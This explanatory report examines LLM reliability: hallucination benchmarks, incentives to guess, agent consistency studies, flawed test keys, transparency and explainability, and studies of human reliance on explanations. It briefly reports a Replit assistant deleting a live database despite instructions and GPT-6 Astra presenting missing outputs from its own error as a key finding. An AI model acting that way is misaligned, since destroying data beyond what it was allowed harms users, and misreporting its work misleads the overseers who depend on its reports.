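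Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the task. Stanford HAI reports a second test, by the company Vectara, which measures how often models add false information when they summarise a document. The 15 best models had rates between 1.8% and 5.4%. An experimental version of DeepSeek V3.2 had a rate of 5.3% on this test, while DeepSeek V3.2 had a rate of 82% on AA-Omniscience. When summarising, a model can use the document in the prompt, whereas AA-Omniscience tests what it can recall. The two rates also have different denominators, so a model's hallucination rate needs to be quoted with the name of the test.

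Newer models from the leading companies have since replaced most of these 26, so the ranking is out of date. Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, had early access to one of the replacements, Claude Fable 5.2. He writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) that its remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression, and a measurement on the same 6,000 questions would be stronger evidence.

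### Facts and beliefs

Stanford HAI's summary of the AI Index conflates the AA-Omniscience results with those of KaBLE, a separate benchmark of 13,000 questions. KaBLE tests whether models can distinguish what is true from what somebody believes. In one kind of task, a user states a belief and asks the model whether the user holds it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false.

GPT-4o correctly answered 98.2% of questions about a user's own belief when the belief was true, but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models did far better when the false belief belonged to someone else. The newer models in the study averaged 95% on those questions, compared with 62.6% when the false belief was the user's own.

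A likely cause is that the models corrected the false statement instead of answering the question about the belief. That would often be helpful in a chat, but a model that summarises a witness statement or a patient's account has to report what the person believes. All 24 models in the study are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but they still illustrate how a small change in framing can make a model fail at a task it seemed to do reliably.

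### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers attribute such answers to the two stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts follow a pattern that it can learn, such as spelling, but birthdays don't. Kalai and colleagues show that producing true statements is at least as hard as sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter, because one can call a statement true whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If the model sorts badly, it must also generate errors:

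rate of false output ≳ 2 × rate of sorting errors

The exact version subtracts two terms from the right-hand side. One is small when false statements far outnumber true ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated, which the researchers argue is normal after this stage. For facts without a pattern, the result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the training text is true.

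Further training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" always scores zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and developers who compete on those tests will tend to produce models that guess.

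They want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, since adding a few specialist hallucination tests would leave the incentive in place. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk by one of the paper's co-authors, proposes one point for a right answer, zero for an expression of uncertainty and a negative score for an error. With a penalty of *c* points, answering pays off only when the chance of being right is above

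*c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

so a penalty of one point sets the bar at 50%, and a penalty of nine points sets it at 90%. A test could state this bar in its instructions, and the best strategy would then be to answer only when confidence exceeds it.

Other researchers accept much of this but dispute how far it goes. The most useful criticism comes from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which argues that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but don't separate them by experiment. The study sets out to do this by comparing requests about obscure but real material with requests that have no answer. The distinction matters because new scoring rules can remove only the errors that come from the incentive to guess.

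Human preferences may be another cause of confident guessing. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. If so, changing the scoring of every benchmark would not stop the guessing unless raters' preferences changed too.

Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination can ever be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination on all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. On both views, no model will answer everything correctly, and the disagreement is partly about what counts as a hallucination.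 Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct output, which would include replying "I don't know" to a question that has an answer, whereas OpenAI does not count abstentions.

The AA-Omniscience results only partly support Kalai and colleagues' theory. Many models guessed on most of the questions they couldn't answer, as the theory predicts. But the guessing rate ranged from 22% to 94% across the 26 models, even though developers all face much the same benchmarks, so the incentives evidently leave developers a lot of choice.

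Getting models to follow a stated confidence threshold is also harder than writing one into a test. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to answer or abstain according to a confidence target in the prompt, and notes that an earlier attempt did not make models behave differently for different targets. *I-CALM* (2026) instead tries stating the rewards and penalties in the prompt, without changing the model.

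### How bad are the failures?

A file-management agent that permanently deletes a shared drive once a year does far more harm than one that puts one document in 20 in the wrong folder, even though its accuracy is higher. Rabanser and colleagues mention a real case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite being told not to.

To measure this, they have an LLM judge look for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. Each violation gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and

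safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

An agent with minor violations in 10% of tasks scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975, the same as an agent with severe violations in 2.5% of tasks (1 − 0.025 × 1). Few companies would consider the two equally safe, so companies should look at the number of severe violations as well as the score. Because the scale stops at 1, an unauthorised refund and a deleted database also count equally if the judge rates both as severe.

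The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that people testing agents should check whether humans can undo an agent's actions and keep it under control. When a failure is rare but severe, the chance of recovery may matter more than a small change in how often it happens.

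### Reliability of AI agents

Reliability matters more for agents because they act on their output. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The 165 tasks they took from GAIA involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent talks to a customer and changes bookings in a database. Each agent attempted every task five times.

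Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency (of results, steps taken, and time and money used), robustness, and one minus the Brier score. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a great deal, but reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely between runs of the same task.

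The finding is stronger than it appears because the score should rise with accuracy even if nothing else changes. An agent that always states 100% confidence gets a predictability score of 0.60 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.95 when it is right 95% of the time. Higher accuracy also leaves fewer tasks on which runs can differ.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more. Another possibility is that smaller models fail more tasks on all five runs, which their measure also counts as consistent.

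The study used only one software setup per benchmark, and other setups might give different results. It also set the temperature to zero wherever possible, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than they were in these tests. Some variation remains even at that setting, for example because a busy server groups calculations differently. Reasoning models don't allow the temperature to be changed, so they ran with their defaults, yet they were generally more reliable than the other models.

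### Results for the newest models

The models in the Princeton study are older than today's best. The most informative evidence on the newest models comes from the research group Epoch AI, which tests models on its own work. Six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and staff graded the results against requirements that a human employee would have to meet (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

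In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led by meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models still failed the tasks, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work from an employee. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any of Epoch's own tasks.

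A failure in October shows why self-assessment matters. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone reading only the final report would have seen an interesting result, stated confidently.

Epoch's scores measure the quality of a model's work, not how often the model would repeat it, so they complement the Princeton measures. They may understate progress because Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

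Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports a test of 18 models on simulated nine-hour workdays. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of them and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%. If a day consisted of 20 independent steps that all had to succeed, completing 69.6% of days would require about 98.2% reliability per step, and completing 20% would require about 92.3%. The weaker models may therefore be much closer to the best one on single steps than on whole days.

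### Faults in the tests

Benchmarks can be unreliable too. An earlier study found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions, so an agent that handled every customer perfectly could have lost marks on nearly half the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on the other 26 tasks with their results on the full set. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose for all agents. Calibration also improved noticeably, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, since a faulty key can produce the same wrong verdict every time.

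Such errors are probably common. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, verified one, judged three to be flawed, and had too little information to decide on the other four. The sample is small, and Epoch may have picked benchmarks that it already doubted. Errors in answer keys matter more as models improve. If 5% of a key is wrong, a model that scores 94% may have almost no room for real improvement on the test, and one that scores 99% probably had access to the key.

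That last problem is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the training data. Gupta and colleagues note that researchers at the TrustNLP workshop were already studying it in 2023. A contaminated test measures memory, and it may also make a model look more consistent, because a memorised answer is likely to vary less than one the model has to work out. Agents with web access can also find the answers online during the test. Outsiders can seldom rule out contamination because companies disclose so little about it. Testers can keep their questions secret or, as with TrustGen, generate new ones. Rabanser and colleagues recommend also varying the setting when testing agents, for instance by renaming data fields or reordering a tool's responses.

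A model's answers depend partly on how a question is worded, so its test results do too. A benchmark with one fixed prompt may rank one model above another because the prompt happens to suit it better. Testing several wordings and reporting the spread of results addresses this problem but multiplies the number of test runs.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists further reasons why a ranking of agents may be unreliable, including the sample of tasks, the mix of easy and hard ones, and the choice of judge. With 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of an agent's score in a single run. The review recommends analysing how much each of these contributes to the variation in scores. This might show that an agent leads only because a few tasks suit it, in which case a buyer with different tasks should ignore the lead.

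The formulas also need checking. Four readers of an early version of the Princeton paper found a mistake in its outcome-consistency calculation, and the researchers corrected it before the conference version appeared.

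## Does a model need to be transparent or explainable to be reliable?

A model can be reliable even if nobody can explain its outputs and its developer publishes nothing about it. But to know that it is reliable, people need information, mainly about how it performs in tests. Explanations become more valuable in situations the tests don't cover, and a general-purpose LLM faces many more of these than a system that does one job.

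### None of the three guarantees another

Olmo 3, one of the top models on the Openness Index, is about as transparent as an LLM can be, since anyone can download its weights, training data and code. According to *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, an engineer with such access who wanted to know why a model made a mistake could troubleshoot the code, but couldn't interpret the numbers in the network or the billions of calculations made with them. A system can also be explainable without being transparent. For example, a pharmacy's app could show the exact calculation behind each dose while its maker published nothing about how it was built.

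An explanation can also be clear, and even faithful, when the answer is wrong. Suppose an LLM finds the leaflet for a different medicine, reads "10 milligrams per kilogram" and correctly multiplies by a weight of 12 kilograms. Its explanation fully accounts for its answer of 120 milligrams, but the correct dose is 180. LLMs can also write fluent explanations of things they do badly. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) warns that the features people use to judge trustworthiness may then systematically mislead them.

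A treatment can give dependable results before anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes LLMs as reliable transmitters of information that other people have reasoned out, with no access to the reasons it is well founded. LLMs also hallucinate, as the paper discusses, so "reliable" is too strong for them in general, but it could fit an LLM that people have tested thoroughly on one narrow task.

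### Is transparency an "enabling principle"?

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues call transparency and explainability "enabling principles" of trustworthiness. A model can be reliable without either, but people may need them to find out that it is. An outsider could estimate a public chatbot's failure rate without the developer's help by asking it 3,000 dosing questions. But they would also want to know whether the developer had trained the model on those questions and whether it had changed the model since the test, which usually only the developer can tell them. So people need some transparency to be confident that a model is reliable. They don't need explainability for this, because neither fact concerns why the model gave a particular answer.

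If transparency enables reliability in this loose sense, reliability also enables transparency. Published error rates and explanations are of little use if the tests or tools that produced them are unreliable.

### Trusting a system on its record

The philosophical case for relying on opaque systems is called computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed it for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied it to medical AI. On this view, a person is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma imagine a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Staff may believe its output without knowing how it works, provided that they have good evidence of its reliability. They list four kinds:

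- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is only an artefact of how someone built the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgement of experts

They also argue that explanation methods don't solve opacity. To explain an opaque algorithm, researchers typically build a second one, which might produce a heat map showing which parts of the input mattered. But the heat map is evidence only if the second algorithm is trustworthy, and that algorithm may be as opaque as the first.

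This objection holds against a heat map that nobody has tested, but it is too broad. If a record of success can justify relying on an opaque dosing system, it can also justify relying on an opaque explanation tool. Researchers can test explanations by acting on them. When they changed a single refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's accuracy recovered, which supports their explanation whether or not the tool that suggested it is transparent.

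Part of the dispute is over the word "transparency", which Durán and Jongsma use to mean making a system's inner workings interpretable. Most people would call that explainability. Their four kinds of evidence all require information about the system, such as test results and records of past use. Doctors would have very little of this information if the developer and the hospitals kept it secret. Computational reliabilism therefore does not require explainability, but it still requires transparency in the ordinary sense.

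Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that Durán and Jongsma say their approach doesn't require transparency, yet elsewhere call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. The second passage is explicitly about inner workings, so the two statements conflict. Durán later takes the more consistent position that justification doesn't depend on showing the algorithm's inner workings at all.

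Durán and Jongsma don't conclude that doctors should simply follow a reliable system. If such a system correctly predicts that a premature baby is at high risk of sepsis, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups are justified in believing the prediction, but the prediction doesn't establish which group is acting rightly.

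### A good test score can be misleading

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a notorious neural network from 2016, which Wu and Zhang trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell convicted or wanted people from people with no convictions. Its AUC was 0.954. Durán reads this as about 95% accuracy, but AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random person from the first group than to a random person from the second. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

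Durán argues that the score still does not justify believing that a person is a criminal because of their face. Test performance is only one of Durán's three types of evidence for reliability, and the classifier fails on the other two, sound scientific practice and the scrutiny of a scientific community.

The conclusion is right but awkward for reliabilism. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time, and this algorithm's outputs were mostly true on the available photographs. People reject it because they know of no mechanism that connects the shape of a mouth with crime, and they suspect that the network used some other difference between the photographs. Their objection is a demand for an explanation, or something very close to one. Durán concedes in a footnote that a supporter of explanation methods could argue this way.

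*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on images from mobile machines. The word describes the equipment, not the patient's body. Such a network could do well in tests at one hospital and much worse at another with different machines. An explanation showing that the network used this word would let people predict that failure before it affected any patients.

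Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that correctly learns that patients from one postcode, which is near a toxic factory, tend to have more severe cancer. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the system's predictions don't change, so it now overestimates the severity of cancer there. Doctors who follow it remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and nobody sees the mistake because the tumours are gone. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it. An explanation that mentioned the postcode might also reveal it, at lower cost.

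### Uses that no test covers

These arguments have more force for LLMs, because people use them for so many things. Suppose two models give a dose of 180 milligrams for a child who weighs 12 kilograms. One multiplies the child's weight by the dose per kilogram, while the other has learned that 180 is a common dose for toddlers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that to know when to trust an LLM's output, people need to distinguish robust, general procedures from fragile heuristics like the second model's.

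For a product that only calculates doses of this medicine, thorough testing can show whether the model is reliable. Testing every weight from 3 to 40 kilograms in 100-gram steps takes 371 questions, and the second model would fail most of them. Nobody can list every question that a general-purpose model might be asked. It takes about 300 passes in a row to be fairly confident that a failure rate is below 1%, so testing 1,000 kinds of task would take 300,000 passes, and users would soon bring kinds that weren't tested.

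The four kinds of evidence in computational reliabilism are all weaker for LLMs. Validation covers only the tasks that somebody thought to test. Robustness analysis can try only a few of the ways to word a request. A history of use becomes partly outdated whenever the developer replaces the model, and an expert in one field can't vouch for answers in another. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that the reliability of IBM's Watson for Oncology differed between hospitals, even though it had only one task. Reliabilism can justify depending on a particular version of an LLM for a particular task under tested conditions, but not on the model in general.

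Knowing how a model reached its answers would help people foresee failures in situations the tests didn't cover, but current tools provide that knowledge only occasionally, and mostly for narrow behaviours. The best method described earlier for detecting unfaithful reasoning was wrong about a quarter of the time.

### Challenging a decision

Explanations are useful for accountability as well as for foreseeing failures. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that people need to know the rationale for a decision to question and challenge it, and that this separates accountability from merely providing information.

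An account of how a model arrived at its output is different from a good reason for that output, and the argument, though persuasive, conflates the two. A pharmacist can justify a dose of 180 milligrams with the leaflet and a multiplication, even if the LLM that suggested it reached it another way. Such a justification is enough when the answer can be checked independently. It isn't enough for someone refused a loan, who wants to know what counted against them, because a good reason that played no part in the decision would hide the real one.

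People can challenge some predictions without an explanation of how the model made them. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin notes that if 1% of the entries contain a typing error, more than half of all forms will have at least one. For 130 independent entries, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A defendant needs to see the form to find such an error, so this kind of challenge depends on transparency.

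Rudin also objects that companies can profit from an opaque system without being responsible for its individual mistakes. A prisoner may serve extra years because of an error, while the company that sold the tool is unaffected. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they don't fully understand. This shows that responsibility is possible without explanation, but a hospital knows what its scanner is for and roughly how it fails, which is less true of an LLM. If a doctor can't tell when an LLM is likely to be wrong, holding the doctor responsible for its errors seems unfair and may protect the developer. As of November 2026, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* still described the division of legal and professional responsibility for AI-supported diagnoses as unresolved.

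Véliz and colleagues add that an opaque system can hide value judgements. For example, it may recommend chemotherapy on the assumption that a longer life is worth more pain, and a patient who would choose differently can't see that assumption. Durán and Jongsma suggest that such systems should rank several treatments and describe their risks, which would help even if the ranking weren't explained.

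### Would a simpler model do?

Rudin's main proposal is that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. In data from Broward County, Florida, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

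Rudin also gives an example in which interpretability improved accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Because the researchers could understand the models, they found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about its origin. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

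These examples come mostly from data in tables, with columns such as age and number of arrests. They refute the view that interpretability *always* requires giving up accuracy, but they don't show that anyone could build an interpretable model that drafts letters, translates and answers medical questions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) expects that the mandate would rarely, if ever, allow opaque models in high-stakes decisions, but it was published before LLMs were good enough to be considered for much of this work. The mandate would also be hard to enforce because, as *No silver bullet* points out, "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition.

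Rudin's idea is still useful for parts of a task. A product could use an LLM to identify the child's weight and the medicine from the parent's message, show both for confirmation, and then pass them to an ordinary calculator, since multiplying 15 by 12 doesn't require an LLM. The parent could then check everything that determines the dose, and only the reading of the message would depend on the LLM.

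When an opaque system is more accurate, some ethicists regard a general preference for simpler models as a "lethal prejudice", since patients would die from avoidable errors. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret, and that an accurate system does no good if they don't use it. Suppose doctors alone are right 85% of the time, an opaque system 95% and an interpretable one 92%. Doctors who follow the opaque system for half their patients would be right 90% of the time overall, compared with 92% for doctors who follow the interpretable one for all of them. This argument depends on what doctors actually do, however, and better training might change that.

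Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque medical systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks explainability. This distinction is sensible, provided that the human in charge has the time and knowledge to disagree with the system.

### A proof too long to read

Experts accepted a proof released on 20 November 2026 before anyone could have read it in full. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of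 Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

Readers can accept the result without trusting Claude, because Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Claude could have produced thousands of wrong attempts along the way without weakening the final proof. Confidence in the proof depends on the kernel and on whether the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis. People can check the statement because it is short compared with the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already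 presented a formal version of it for Lean's main library.

The proof is therefore completely open to inspection and as reliable as any result in mathematics, but at its original length it explained very little. A 76,000-line version followed five days later, which would take about 26 days to read at the same speed. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed this version too. Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is, so the shorter version is valuable even though the first had already proved the theorem.

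This kind of checking also works outside pure mathematics. Amazon Web Services uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, its language for specifying who may access what. But it works only where people can state exactly what counts as a correct result. No kernel can check whether a chatbot gave a parent good advice, or whether a summary of a contract left out an important clause. So although the Riemann proof is strong evidence of what Claude can do in mathematics with an expert's guidance, it is not evidence that Claude is reliable where nothing would catch its mistakes.

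### Twenty ways to improve trustworthiness

Developers also try to make models more trustworthy directly. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues collected 20 strategies from 19 papers and labelled each with the attributes it is supposed to improve. Sorted by the three dimensions, the labels look like this:

| Labels | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Reliability, plus transparency or explainability | Retrieval-augmented generation; expressing uncertainty |
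| Reliability, but neither of the others | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Transparency and explainability | Contextual explanations; the RAG-Ex framework; audits after release; knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts); tools such as LIME and SHAP |
| Transparency only | Human review of outputs; evaluation; blockchain |
| Explainability only | Self-explanations; chain of thought; external tools such as search engines |
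| None of the three | Training; stakeholder feedback; prompt engineering; examples in the prompt; human-feedback training; data curation |

The researchers say that 14 of the 20 strategies concern transparency or explainability, though their table has 13. Only three are labelled "reliability". The labels record what a strategy is meant to do, and the researchers leave testing to future work, so the low count doesn't mean that developers neglect reliability. Some labels are odd. A search engine mainly helps a model get facts right, yet its only label is explainability. Chain of thought has the same label, although tests that put hints in the prompt show that written reasoning often omits what influenced the answer.

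**Retrieval-augmented generation** adds relevant passages from a collection of documents to a model's prompt. Software divides the documents into passages and converts each into a vector. It then converts the user's question in the same way and selects the passages with the most similar vectors. Retrieval can improve reliability, because the model no longer has to recall the information from training, and transparency, because the user can open the source.

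Both the search and the answer can go wrong. If the search finds the right leaflet 95% of the time and the model then uses it correctly 96% of the time, about 91% of answers will be properly based on the right leaflet. In Vectara's test, even the best models sometimes failed at the second step, adding false information when they summarised a document they were given. Retrieval doesn't ensure good calibration either, as the overconfident models in the *CalibraRL* study showed.

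The table also lists "faithfulness" as a benefit of retrieval, but the word has two meanings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes output that agrees with the text a model was given from an explanation that reflects how the model reached its answer. Retrieval helps with the first, but a link to the right leaflet doesn't show that the model used the leaflet.

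**Fine-tuning** continues a model's training on selected examples. In the supervised kind, people supply good responses for the model to imitate. In training from human feedback, they compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to give each response a score *r* that predicts their choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If A scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the LLM to produce higher-scoring responses. This training rewards whatever the raters like, so it improves reliability only as far as the raters can recognise a correct answer and prefer it to a confident or flattering one.

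Fine-tuning experiments have had mixed effects across dimensions of trustworthiness. Gupta and colleagues describe two from 2024. Fu and colleagues trained models on examples of refusals, which helped the models deal with malicious long documents, such as manuals for illegal activities, while still doing harmless tasks. Bui and von der Wense trained small added modules instead of the whole network. Accuracy at classifying text stayed close to that of full fine-tuning, but the effect on fairness varied between social groups, and existing bias got worse in some settings. A developer who measured only accuracy would have missed these effects on fairness.

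**Expressing uncertainty** means giving a confidence level with an answer, or declining to answer. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If it declines the 20 it is least sure of, and 15 of those would have been wrong, 75 of its remaining 80 answers are right, or about 94%. Its answers are more reliable, but users get five fewer correct ones. This works only if the model's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability had improved on only one of their two benchmarks. The table also labels this strategy "explainability", although a confidence level such as "60% sure" doesn't give a reason for the answer.

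### Measured conflicts between dimensions

Improving one dimension can damage another. Stanford HAI describes a 2024 experiment by Kemmerzell and Schreiner, who trained image classifiers on four sets of face photographs and changed the training to improve one property at a time.

| Change to training | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise, to protect individuals' data | Privacy | Accuracy (by up to 33 percentage points), explainability, fairness |
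| Adjustments for fairness | Fairness, but only on the least balanced dataset | Explainability, robustness |
| More varied images, for robustness | Robustness, explainability, accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |

No method improved every dimension. Stanford HAI concludes that improving one dimension tends to worsen another, but the last row is a partial exception, because robustness, explainability and accuracy all rose. Whether two dimensions conflict seems to depend on the method at least as much as on the dimensions. The models were image classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about LLMs.

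Stanford HAI's evidence on LLMs comes from a comparison of 11 older models by Cecchini and colleagues (2024). GPT-4 led on robustness (0.91 out of 1) and accuracy (0.67), while Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output (0.98). Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 on avoiding toxic output, so a model can be good at one thing and bad at another. The models differed in many other ways, however, so the comparison doesn't show that improving one causes the other to decline. Llama 2 7B's high score may also reflect a general tendency to refuse, since the version in *TrustLLM* turned down many harmless requests.

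*On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023), by Brandl and colleagues, is the most direct study of explainability and fairness in language models. According to Gupta and colleagues, methods that improved one did not reliably improve the other. This is weaker than a trade-off, but it means a developer can't assume that improving one will also improve the other.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, make the stronger claim that fairness, accuracy and explainability are in a deep structural tension that better engineering can't remove. Rudin's three rules are a counterexample to the tension between accuracy and explainability, at least with simple data. Popoola and Sheppard are more convincing when they argue that explanations can themselves be unfair. If a dosing app gave every parent the same accurate explanation in English,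 parents who read little English would be less able to notice that the weight was wrong.

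## Do disclosure and explanations help people rely on models appropriately?

Explanations tend to make people more willing to accept an LLM's answers, including wrong ones. Links to good sources and statements of uncertainty that match how likely an answer is to be right are more useful, because they can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. However, many people ignore the links. Disclosing that a person or company used AI often lowers people's trust in them, which is an improvement only if people trusted them too much before.

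### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

People rely on a model appropriately when they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Appropriate reliance is the behavioural side of calibrated trust, and it is easier to measure. Experimenters who know the correct answers only have to count:

share of good decisions = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) ÷ all answers

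Suppose 100 parents each ask a chatbot for a dose, and it is right 80 times. Adding an explanation to each answer might have this effect:

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | All answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| With explanation | 64 | 14 | 78 | 70 |

Parents now accept more answers and would probably report in a survey that they trust the chatbot more, but they make no more good decisions than before. They are arguably worse off, because the explanation leads four parents to give a wrong dose, while it only saves four others a needless look at the leaflet.

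The share of good decisions also depends on how often the model is right. Parents who accepted every answer would make 80 good decisions, more than either group in the table, without exercising any judgement. Researchers therefore need to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured both rates among 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. Theta was right half the time, though participants didn't know that. Each of its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The explanations gave supporting details for the answer, as chatbots normally do, not an account of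 how the model produced it.

| Response included | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations alone raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by almost 5. People made slightly more good decisions overall, so explanations helped a little more than in the example of the 100 parents. But Kim and colleagues don't report a statistically significant difference between the two increases, so the gain may be due to chance. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, which is what appropriate reliance requires.

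Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. This is why people with neither kind of help accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Effects on everyday questions could be larger or smaller.

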